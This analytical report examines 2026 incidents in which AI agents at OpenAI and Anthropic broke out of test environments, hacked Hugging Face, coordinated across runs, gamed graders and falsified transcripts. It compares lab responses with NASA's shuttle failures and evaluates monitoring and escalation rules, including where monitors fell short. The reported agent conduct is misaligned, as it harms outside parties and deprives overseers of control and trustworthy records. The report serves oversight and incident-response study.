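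The published trends omit most of what a reader would need to answer that question. OpenAI's text describes their direction but gives no rates, and the graph of serious communication uses an enlarged scale, so the sharp rise may have started from a very low level. The graph of probing covers only part of one run. OpenAI includes no comparison with a run in which the tasks worked, and no count of faulty tasks at each stage. If tasks broke more often late in the run, probing could have risen without any change in the model. A more skilled model might also find more ways out without being more willing to use them.

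OpenAI improved its search with hindsight, but it doesn't report how many cases the search misses or flags by mistake. The most useful missing figure is what share of the agents that met a fault went out of bounds, measured at successive checkpoints. The share of out-of-bounds agents that were rewarded for it would show how strongly training reinforced the behavior.

These gaps leave more doubt about the size and cause of the trend than about whether the problem exists. In a June progress report, a month before the breach, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

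### Why a clean record can mislead

To stop the behavior, a lab can repair the environment, train the model against that specific behavior, or train it against the wider tendency to cross limits when a task goes wrong.

| Response | What it changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the environment | Agents no longer meet this fault | The model's readiness to get around a different fault |
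| Train against the observed behavior | This route loses its reward whenever the grader detects it | Other routes, and this one wherever the grader misses it |
| Train against the wider tendency | Staying within limits and reporting a broken task earn rewards across many kinds of task | Crossing limits in situations unlike those in training |

If the lab then reruns its usual tests and finds no incidents, it can't tell whether the model has learned to respect limits in general, has learned only to avoid one route, or simply hasn't encountered a fault.

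Experiments on other kinds of misbehavior show that results can depend heavily on the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code in response to classroom-style requests. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But they gave misaligned answers to some of the same questions at a significant rate when the questions were wrapped in classroom wording that resembled the training data. Versions of GPT-4o with the same training gave almost no misaligned answers to most questions, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

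*Countdown-Code* (2026) deliberately produced a similar split. Two small models were trained with an extra sentence in their prompt hinting that the test could be passed, and they learned to exploit a loophole in nearly every run. When the researchers removed the sentence, the exploitation almost vanished. The paper concludes that the behavior depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalized it. This is encouraging for efforts to keep cheating from spreading to ordinary use, but it also means that testing either model without the sentence would have revealed almost no exploitation.

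Even small changes in a task's wording can affect how often a model misbehaves. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two nearly identical tasks in which a model checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a research grant renewal application. A lab that replays an incident with a slightly different role for the agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had solved the problem.

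A lab has to test a model on new faults to tell whether the model has changed or only its environment has been repaired. Each test should include a different broken tool or impossible task, a harmless way to break the rules, and an easy way to report the problem. Anthropic's simulated hacking challenge came close to this, and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in it much less often than Mythos 5. A repair can't explain the improvement, since neither model could succeed within the permitted scope.

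OpenAI's August 2026 plan combines all three responses. Besides tightening its networks, the company said it would add reward models (models that score behavior during training) to discourage misaligned actions across its reinforcement learning. It also planned to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures, and to set severity thresholds at which staff intervene during a run. Those thresholds will work only if staff record incidents as model behavior and not just as faults.

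Penalties can also damage the evidence. OpenAI's trends depend on models writing down their intentions, and it describes its models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive graders. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents seeking to falsify their recorded actions seemed uninterested in altering their recorded reasoning. They weren't sure why, but suggested it might be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Punishing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought could teach it to write less there while acting the same way. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new reward models will read the reasoning.

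Repair should still come first, because broken tasks do cause this behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models to cheat on 103 coding problems that had incorrect tests and known loopholes, with hints about the loopholes in the prompt. To produce comparison models that didn't cheat, it used the same environment with every loophole closed. A lab that fixes its faulty tasks before training can therefore prevent the habit from forming. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and each patch removes one source of reward for cheating.

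But the comparison models in that experiment had never learned to cheat in the faulty environment. The experiment is evidence for repairing tasks early, but much weaker evidence that a repair undoes what a model has already learned. OpenAI's models will also keep encountering faults that nobody has found.

A habit may also pass to other models, because labs use some models to generate training data for others. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial records of agents at work, produced by a model prompted to include harmful actions. Removing those actions from the records didn't remove the misalignment that the training caused. The researchers suspect that less visible patterns in the records, such as the order of tool calls, carried the tendency, but they hadn't yet tested this. If the result holds for real training runs, a lab can't make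 an affected model's data safe to reuse just by deleting the incidents. It would need to know which later models had learned from that data.

### How far to trust the transcripts

Both the trends and any later diagnosis rely on transcripts, and some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify parts of theirs. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In the falsified parts, the recorded command or its result didn't match what had happened.

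Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have returned one word returned another. The agent had to set up the deception in steps that remained visible earlier in the transcript, and it usually stated in its reasoning what it was doing. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they couldn't rule it out because more successful falsification would be harder to see. Their search also missed some known cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

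The 7% figure comes from the investigators' transcripts, which were mainly from agents that had used the board between July 7 and July 13. Agents shared the technique on the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the wider experiment never joined it, so the rate among all of them was probably lower.

OpenAI sounded more reassuring when it wrote that none of the attempts it observed had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That statement covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed in its own reviews and the logs used by graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues wrote about the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm its claims.

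Both statements could be true. OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents couldn't influence. Or its logs may be intact in the sense that nobody edited them, but still contain false results. In that case, a monitor could misread what the agent did at that step. OpenAI doesn't specify which it means, but it could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs it has in mind.

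Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of its transcript by July 13. Their evidence for later days is weaker. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server's machines by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until July 20, so the agents could have deleted or edited messages before then. The investigators think such tampering is unlikely to have changed the record much, because the agents had little reason to do it.

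As far as anyone can tell, ordinary technical problems removed more material than deception did. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had reset, and some broke off early. The investigators believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The missing part may not be representative, because some agents crashed their own runs while experimenting with risky techniques. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

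The evidence also depends on reading the records correctly. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have caught it.

### Containment and the locked model

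About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down all workloads using models from that model's family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the other available copies. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the family, which it had identified later.

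Wijk and colleagues began their work at OpenAI that evening and could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues could read what the model had written, but they couldn't change one detail of its situation and see whether it acted differently. Anthropic had overturned its own first explanation by doing reruns of this kind. The lockdown also makes one of OpenAI's results harder to interpret, because OpenAI didn't name the model it used to test its production harness and prompt. If the research model was already unavailable, the test used a different one.

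OpenAI had good reason to act quickly, because the model had helped break into another company and nobody yet knew the extent of the damage. Leaving evidence in place was also dangerous. Investigators would have wanted the keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, but on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found these files and used them to regain administrator access.

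The two aims conflict less if staff copy the evidence before they clear it, as OpenAI did with the package server's storage and the agents' outside account. Locking the model's weights was also much better than deleting them, because a lab can reverse a lock. The remaining problem is delay, mostly in finding out why the model acted as it did, since logs can answer many questions about what it did.

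A controlled replay would carry some risk, and OpenAI's experience shows why no sandbox should be trusted too much. But the replay would need only a few agents on an isolated machine, with a saved copy of the board and no connection to shared services. Although it couldn't reproduce the interaction of 1,200 agents, it could restart a single agent at the moment it first read the board and test whether the agent would still join if it had an easy way to report an impossible task. OpenAI's conditions for running the affected models again include a restricted environment, monitoring and review, but its report doesn't mention replaying the incident as a reason to run them.

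## Why organisations treat warning signs as routine faults

In May, June and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs that agents were crossing limits, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. Researchers who study accidents have described similar failures in organizations unrelated to AI. In most of their accounts, people saw the warning signs but mistook them for a kind of problem they already understood.

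### Turner's incubation period

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared British public inquiry reports on three major disasters. The disasters had several features in common, including rigid institutional beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and what he called decoy phenomena. A decoy is a visible problem that takes up people's attention while a more dangerous one develops.

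Turner called the time before a disaster its incubation period. In this period, events that don't fit the organization's beliefs about its hazards accumulate, and staff overlook them, misunderstand them or come to see them as normal. According to *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, he thought disasters arose from cognitive and sociological factors interacting, so neither careless individuals nor a bad organization chart would fully explain one. The lecture slides *A incubação dos desastres* reproduce a definition by Turner and his co-author Pidgeon, in which a disaster follows from the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate.

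OpenAI's package server resembles a decoy because responders dealt competently with the compromise they found there in July 2026, while the agents' habit of contacting one another and looking for a way out got much less attention. Different groups of staff each knew something about that habit but hadn't shared it, as Turner's account would predict.

A weakness of Turner's method is that he started from disasters. Many organisations that never have one may also hold rigid beliefs and neglect complaints. The features he identified help explain how a disaster developed, but they don't show how likely an organisation with those features is to have one.

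### Vaughan and the Challenger decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted to know why NASA had kept launching.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage as the normalization of deviance, a process by which departures from an organization's norms become ingrained. Engineers acknowledged each new sign of danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. At the next review, they compared the damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design, so the standard fell a little with each flight without anyone deciding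 to lower it.

Repairs helped lead NASA to see the space shuttle's O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work. When engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers that launching was unsafe.

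In *System Effects*, her later comparison of Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan argued that continuing to launch made sense to the people involved at the time. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts showed anomalies on every mission, so O-ring damage didn't stand out as the danger signal it appears to be in hindsight. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she attributed the decision to launch to NASA's "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger" rather than to recklessness.

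Staff at AI labs also work among constant faults, but there is little evidence of the shifting standard at the center of Vaughan's theory. NASA formally accepted O-ring damage again and again. OpenAI's published record contains one clear decision, on June 27, to let the agents' activity continue. It doesn't show whether the responders relied on earlier cases that had ended harmlessly. On the evidence so far, Turner's idea of incubation describes the events at OpenAI that summer better than Vaughan's idea of normalization does.

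### How a label decided who looked at Columbia

During Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced how NASA had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

NASA's design requirements prohibited the space shuttle's external tank from shedding foam. But many pieces of debris hit Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. As more flights landed safely, engineers and managers increasingly treated foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning something to repair before the next flight.

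NASA also had labels for problems. An "in-family" problem was one that NASA had experienced, analyzed and understood, while an "out-of-family" problem was new or outside the expected range. The In-Flight Anomaly label had the strongest effect, because it required a specific NASA organization to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it was no threat. The table covers four losses of foam from the tank's left bipod ramp.

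| Flight | NASA's label | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, June 1983 | In-Flight Anomaly | NASA repaired the shuttle's heat shield and closed the case; the closing documents mention no correction to the foam |
| Columbia, June 1992 | Two In-Flight Anomalies, in separate offices | One office accepted the damage as a flight risk, and the other decided it was not a safety issue |
| Atlantis, October 2002 | An "action" for the tank project | NASA launched two more shuttles before the project had to report the cause |
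| Columbia, January 2003 | Out-of-family at first | Engineers formed a team to assess the damage, but no senior manager took charge of it |

The 1983 closure closely resembles OpenAI's response on July 5 and 6, 2026. NASA repaired what the foam had hit, and OpenAI repaired the server its agents had broken into. Both repairs were necessary, but neither changed the source of the damage. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Board warned that investigators often identify a technical flaw and an individual's error, correct both, and then fall into "the belief that the problem is solved".

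The label managers gave the foam loss in 2002 affected what later reviewers saw. A group that analyzed launch photographs had recommended classifying it as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier case of this kind that it had noticed. Managers classified it as an "action" instead. Program rules didn't require anyone to discuss an unfinished action before the next launch, and the review documents for Columbia's last flight don't mention the foam loss.

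In January 2003 the strike was first labelled out-of-family, which was correct. NASA's procedures therefore called for a Tiger Team, a group with defined duties that answers to the mission's managers. The engineers instead became a "Debris Assessment Team", which no procedure covered. The Board thought the right people were working on the right problem, but in "organizational limbo".

When engineers wanted military images of the shuttle's wing, the request went through an engineering department, so managers took it for something the engineers would like to have rather than an operational need. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, but never asked the engineers who were analyzing the strike. NASA cancelled its inquiry to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it. A manager then told the engineers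 that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which meant proving the damage was bad before they could get the images they wanted to assess it. One safety official was told the strike was "in-family", meaning a known type of problem, and NASA's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle managers.

The engineers' doubts also got less attention as their analysis moved up the organisation. Their damage model had never been tested on anything close to the size of this piece of foam, which the Board estimated at 400 times the volume of the largest test object. They stressed this uncertainty in their briefing. The summary that reached Ham's team on January 24 mentioned it only briefly, the discussion ended with the strike described as "a turnaround issue", and the official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

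OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with its own categories of safety and security incidents. A security responder who finds a compromised server knows what to do and whom to tell, but it is less clear who should handle the finding that agents in separate tests have been leaving each other messages. OpenAI's account of the weeks before July 19 doesn't mention anyone referring the matter to alignment staff.

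### Schedules and near misses

NASA had also promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told the Board there had been no undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal of it, and the Board believed the workforce. If NASA had delayed the flight after the October 2002 foam loss, the station's crew would have stayed past their 180-day limit and the February 2004 launch would have been late.

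There is documented schedule pressure at AI companies too. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited release dates when two employees raised concerns about monitoring, and Irregular worked to short deadlines. Schedules could plausibly have influenced how staff handled alerts, but this evidence doesn't establish that they did in any particular case, including the decision of June 27.

People also mistake a lucky escape for evidence that a fault is harmless. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the metal underneath. The shuttle landed, but only by chance did a thick aluminum plate cover that spot, and the mission's commander later told the Board that the shuttle might otherwise have burned through. When debris hit Columbia 14 years later, managers declined even to have the crew inspect the damage.

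Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this effect with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss similarly to the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed, even though luck had separated the near miss from the failure.

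In another experiment, students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover. They received payoffs based on their results and saw estimates of possible wheel damage. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often because the risk felt lower to them. These experiments include a comparison group, which Turner's and Vaughan's histories lack, but a student running a simulated rover has far less at stake than a NASA manager.

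How people see a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, and fewer after near misses they saw as disasters that almost happened.

A safe outcome is often only weak evidence of safety. After the October 2002 foam loss, the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. As far as NASA knew at the time, only three of those flights had lost foam from the bipod ramp. If each of those losses had a one-in-three chance of destroying the shuttle, there was still about a 30% chance that all three flights would land safely.

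An AI lab should therefore ask what stopped an agent from doing harm. If a network control blocked the agent, the harmless outcome is evidence that the control works. But in late May, OpenAI's agents were already on the internet and using other people's Hugging Face credentials. Nothing known about that episode suggests that OpenAI's controls kept it from getting worse, so it was probably a near miss.

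### Where the shuttle comparison fails

NASA drilled vent holes in the shuttle's foam to relieve trapped gas. The foam could not adapt to this repair, but AI agents can look for a way around one. OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet again within a day of the server's repair. Training can also reward a model for getting around a fault, so the same model may be more inclined to do it a month later. Several weeks without an incident after a repair are therefore weaker evidence that the problem is fixed in an AI lab than a series of safe flights was at NASA.

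In other respects, AI labs have an easier task than NASA did. A lab that has kept the model and its environment can easily rerun an incident many times with small changes, which NASA couldn't do with Columbia's launch. An agent may also write down what it is trying to do. OpenAI's staff could have read the agents' messages, whereas the Columbia engineers had to infer the damage from blurred film.

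The danger to the shuttle was also much clearer. NASA had a written rule against shedding foam and knew that a hole in the heat shield could kill the crew. In June 2026, an OpenAI responder had no comparable history of agents in one company's test breaking into another company. That makes the early decisions easier to excuse than NASA's, though the same decisions would be harder to excuse now.

### Catching a model in the act

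The disasters above involved signs that people misread or played down. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that people might dismiss even a very clear sign. If a developer caught its model trying to escape, staff who wanted to keep using the model could say that models often do strange things, that this may have been a fluke, and that more training would remove the behavior. They would have a strong motive to believe this if the model did much of the company's work and competitors were close behind.

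The obvious response to a warning sign is to stop using the model. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this the "catch-then-shut-down plan" and acknowledges that it may seem an "absurdly weak" request to make of a lab. Shlegeris argues that a company could agree to the plan in advance and still find reasons not to follow it.

A single odd transcript is easy to explain away, but a lab can rerun the episode, and behavior that recurs in most of the reruns is much harder to call a fluke. Evidence can also be useful without leading to a shutdown. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers it plausible that a developer that kept using the model would still devote a far larger share of its resources to the problem. Victims, customers and legislators may also see the evidence and can act on it.

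Events in 2026 provide a partial test of Shlegeris's argument. OpenAI's conduct before July 19 seems to support it, but only loosely, because the argument assumes that staff recognize an escape attempt and the June responders apparently didn't see one. Once OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, it did much more than he might have expected, and took the research model and its derivatives out of use. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company also paused deployment-oriented reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

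OpenAI halted work again in September after an agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests.

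These decisions required sacrifices, and they are evidence against a strong version of Shlegeris's argument, in which developers would just carry on. They are weaker evidence against the version that worried him most. OpenAI acted in July only after its agents had broken into another company, so the pressure to respond came partly from outside. The research model was internal and GPT-6.1 Astra was unreleased, so OpenAI didn't have to take either away from paying customers. The August pause was also short. A better test would be how a developer responds when its own staff catch misbehavior in a model it depends on every day, before anyone else has been harmed.

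The September pause comes closest, if the chatbot query was the trigger. But the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). If that is right, outside targets were again part of the reason.

### The cost of reading too much into faults

A lab can also make the opposite mistake and see intent in an ordinary fault. The Columbia Board nearly made a similar error. Five of the seven known losses of bipod foam had happened on Columbia's flights, which looked like a trend that NASA should have noticed. But the Board then found that NASA had photographed the relevant part of the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and on only 14 of the shuttle Discovery's 30. Columbia probably had more known foam losses because NASA had more pictures of its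 tank.

Counts of AI incidents also depend on how hard people look for them. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, so it would be unfair to conclude that its models behave worse than those of a company that has searched less. Within a lab, the model that staff watch most closely also tends to look the most troublesome.

False suspicion takes up the time of people who are in short supply. Alignment researchers could have spent weeks looking for meaning in the wild parameter values that Meta's engineers traced to a faulty machine. Many of the alerts about OpenAI's coding agents came from staff testing the monitoring system. If responders have to treat every such alert as a possible conspiracy and keep finding nothing, they will probably start to expect nothing and return to the routine closure that the extra scrutiny was supposed to prevent.

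Overstatement can mislead the public as well. Nothing published about Alibaba's ROME agent shows why it mined cryptocurrency, so a claim that it wanted money or independence would be a guess. Skeptics can also cite exaggerated claims to cast doubt on later, better-documented cases.

Innocent explanations need the same caution. Anthropic's July statement about what its models had believed was also a claim about their internal workings, and it proved too strong. A first record is safer if it describes what happened, such as an agent using a shared server to contact an agent in another run. An engineer can write that down before anyone knows why it happened, and a colleague who finds a second case can connect the two.

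## Monitoring and escalation rules that keep the model's conduct under review

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced new rules for catching and handling misconduct by their agents. OpenAI's rules mainly cover how soon staff hear of a problem and when they should stop the work. Anthropic relies more on software that blocks an agent before it acts. Neither company said what its staff must learn about the model before closing a case.

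### OpenAI's path from alert to pause

OpenAI explained its rules in two documents published on August 26, its technical report on the breach and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they describe six steps:

1. An automated monitor reads the agent's available reasoning and its tool calls, looking for signs of misalignment such as deception, reward hacking, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls.
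2. When the monitor flags something, the system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do so within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
4. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
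5. A list of behaviors determines what staff must escalate. It includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls.
6. Named teams take part in the response, and named people have the right to stop the activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told and approve a restart.

Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI announced it.

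| Part of the system | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Monitoring of every workload in which a model has tools | Goal |
| Notification of staff | Running, with 30 minutes as a goal |
| Pages at any hour for severe alerts | Running |
| Pause if staff can't clear a severe alert in 30 minutes | Expected of staff |
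| Automatic termination of an evaluation if nobody answers the page | In development |
| A tool to halt evaluations across the company by type | In development |
| Escalation triggers based on behavior | In development |
| Named teams and decision rights | Promised |
| Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases | Long-term aim |

In the post, OpenAI lists clearer rules on escalation and restarts among the steps it has taken, but in the report it describes them in the future tense.

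The fourth step makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. On June 27, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule would also have saved time on July 19, when responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Even if notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, staff would pause the work within an hour of the monitor's flag.

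But the rule depends on what counts as a false alert. The June alert was accurate because agents had scanned the network. Responders could still have called it a false positive, arguing that scanning is normal in a hacking test. The rule would have required a pause if "false" means the activity never happened. If it also covers activity that staff consider acceptable, the same people could have reached the same decision within the 30 minutes.

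The behavior triggers would make that harder. The responders had found agents in separate runs exchanging messages, a behavior on OpenAI's list, so they would have had to escalate the case whatever they thought of the scan.

### OpenAI's test of its own monitor

Before the breach, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered most use of its internal coding agents and many frontier training runs, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

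The claim comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test. It is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the page or say how many false alarms the same settings would have produced. It's also unclear how much of what OpenAI learned from reviewing past runs went into the system it tested, which matters because a monitor tuned to a known attack will usually perform better on that attack than on the next one.

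The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on July 11, so a page "more than a day" before that would have come by early July 10. Agents had been on the internet since July 8 and had taken over a customer's application on another cloud platform on July 9. A page on July 10 might have protected Hugging Face but would have come too late for that customer.

Paging staff also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the page. OpenAI's staff had an accurate alert two weeks before the breach. In its post, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a stronger admission than the "could have" in its technical report.

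### Anthropic's blocking software and its rules for testers

Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had built a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to recognize when an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for staff to answer a page, though each false alarm ends a run unnecessarily.

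During its pause in riskier reinforcement learning, Anthropic added a similar classifier to those environments, modified so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

The company also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, several of which address the faults behind the July incidents. Before each evaluation, testers should verify that the sandbox is sealed and that the challenge has a solution. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes outside those limits.

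Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This should make incidents rarer and easier to diagnose. If an agent goes online after being falsely told it has no access, its developer can argue that the test misled it. That argument doesn't work if the agent was instructed to stay offline, because it crossed a limit it knew about.

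In his September letter to Anthropic, Casar wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. A week later, Anthropic published a retrospective test of its monitors. The new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A new offline monitor, which reads chains of thought after the fact, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that concerned Anthropic most. The test has the same weakness as OpenAI's, since Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, but it is more informative because Anthropic reported a failure.

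Staff therefore also need records that the agent didn't write. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommended treating an agent's account of itself as "just a claim, not evidence". He also noted that, by Anthropic's account, a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days. It was therefore discovered in late September, several weeks after Anthropic had widened its monitoring. If monitoring covers only new activity, earlier cases can go undiscovered until someone searches the old records.

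People can also dismiss a correct alert. In April, when Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, it froze all changes for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

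Both companies have also kept the model's conduct under review in some cases. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behavior, and changed the environments. Changing the environments alone would have left the learned behavior in place.

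OpenAI described a similar response to unwanted behavior in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, the company said it paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

### A closure record with two entries

A lab could make this the normal way to close a case by requiring separate entries for the environment fault and the model's conduct. The record below is a proposal based on the incidents described so far, not any company's existing practice. The last column fills it in for the June 27 alert, using what OpenAI's staff knew or could have looked up at the time.

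| Entry | What staff record | The June 27 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Environment fault | What was broken or open, and who will repair it | Separate runs shared a login to the package server, and agents could reach other machines through it |
| Model conduct | What the agent did, what limits its instructions set, and what it wrote about them | Agents scanned the research network and used a message board; nobody has yet checked their instructions and reasoning |
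| Preserved evidence | Where to find the transcripts, the model version and a copy of the environment | Transcripts of the runs, a checkpoint, and a copy of the server with the board's messages |
| Replay result | How often the behavior recurs under stated changes, and in how many reruns | Not yet done |
| Similar cases | How many staff found, where they looked, and how many runs met the same fault | At least the internal team's sighting in late May |

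Infrastructure staff could have completed the first entry that day. For the second, someone would have had to read the transcripts and judge whether the hacking test's instructions covered what the agents had done. The instructions might have covered the port sweep, but the message board would have been harder to justify.

The search for similar cases might have helped most, because either the messages from May or the other team's sighting would have shown that the problem predated the evaluation and that stopping or continuing one run wouldn't resolve it. Saving the board would also have preserved messages that the later investigators never saw.

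For the replay, staff could have restarted an agent from just before it first used the board. They could have told one group of copies not to contact other runs and left the instructions unchanged for another. They could also have removed the board and checked whether agents looked for another channel. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, found that AI incidents can be hard to reproduce because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. Staff should therefore record how many reruns they did and the share in which the behavior recurred.

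Fixing the fault would close only the first entry. Someone who studies model behavior and isn't responsible for restarting the runs would have to close the second. Work could resume before then if a named person accepted the remaining risk in writing, so an open question about the model would not have to halt a lab's work for weeks.

The record might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A busy reviewer could have written "expected in a hacking test" under model conduct and signed it. A lab could also decide that an alert doesn't need the record, much as NASA's managers chose a less demanding label for the foam loss in 2002. The behavior triggers that OpenAI is developing would help with this second problem, because contact between separate runs would require the full record regardless of how anyone labeled it.

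US government guidance supports several of these entries. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence" or SI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want labs to preserve model weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them, and to check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The Russian-language summary *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) adds that labs should find the root cause, not just fix the flaw the agent exploited, and record the remaining risks.

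The agencies' definition makes it harder to close a case by blaming a misconfiguration. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that one of the agencies' examples is exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. A second category covers near misses. But the agencies treat an action as instructed if an adversary prompted it, and it's unclear how that would apply to an agent that acted on another agent's message.

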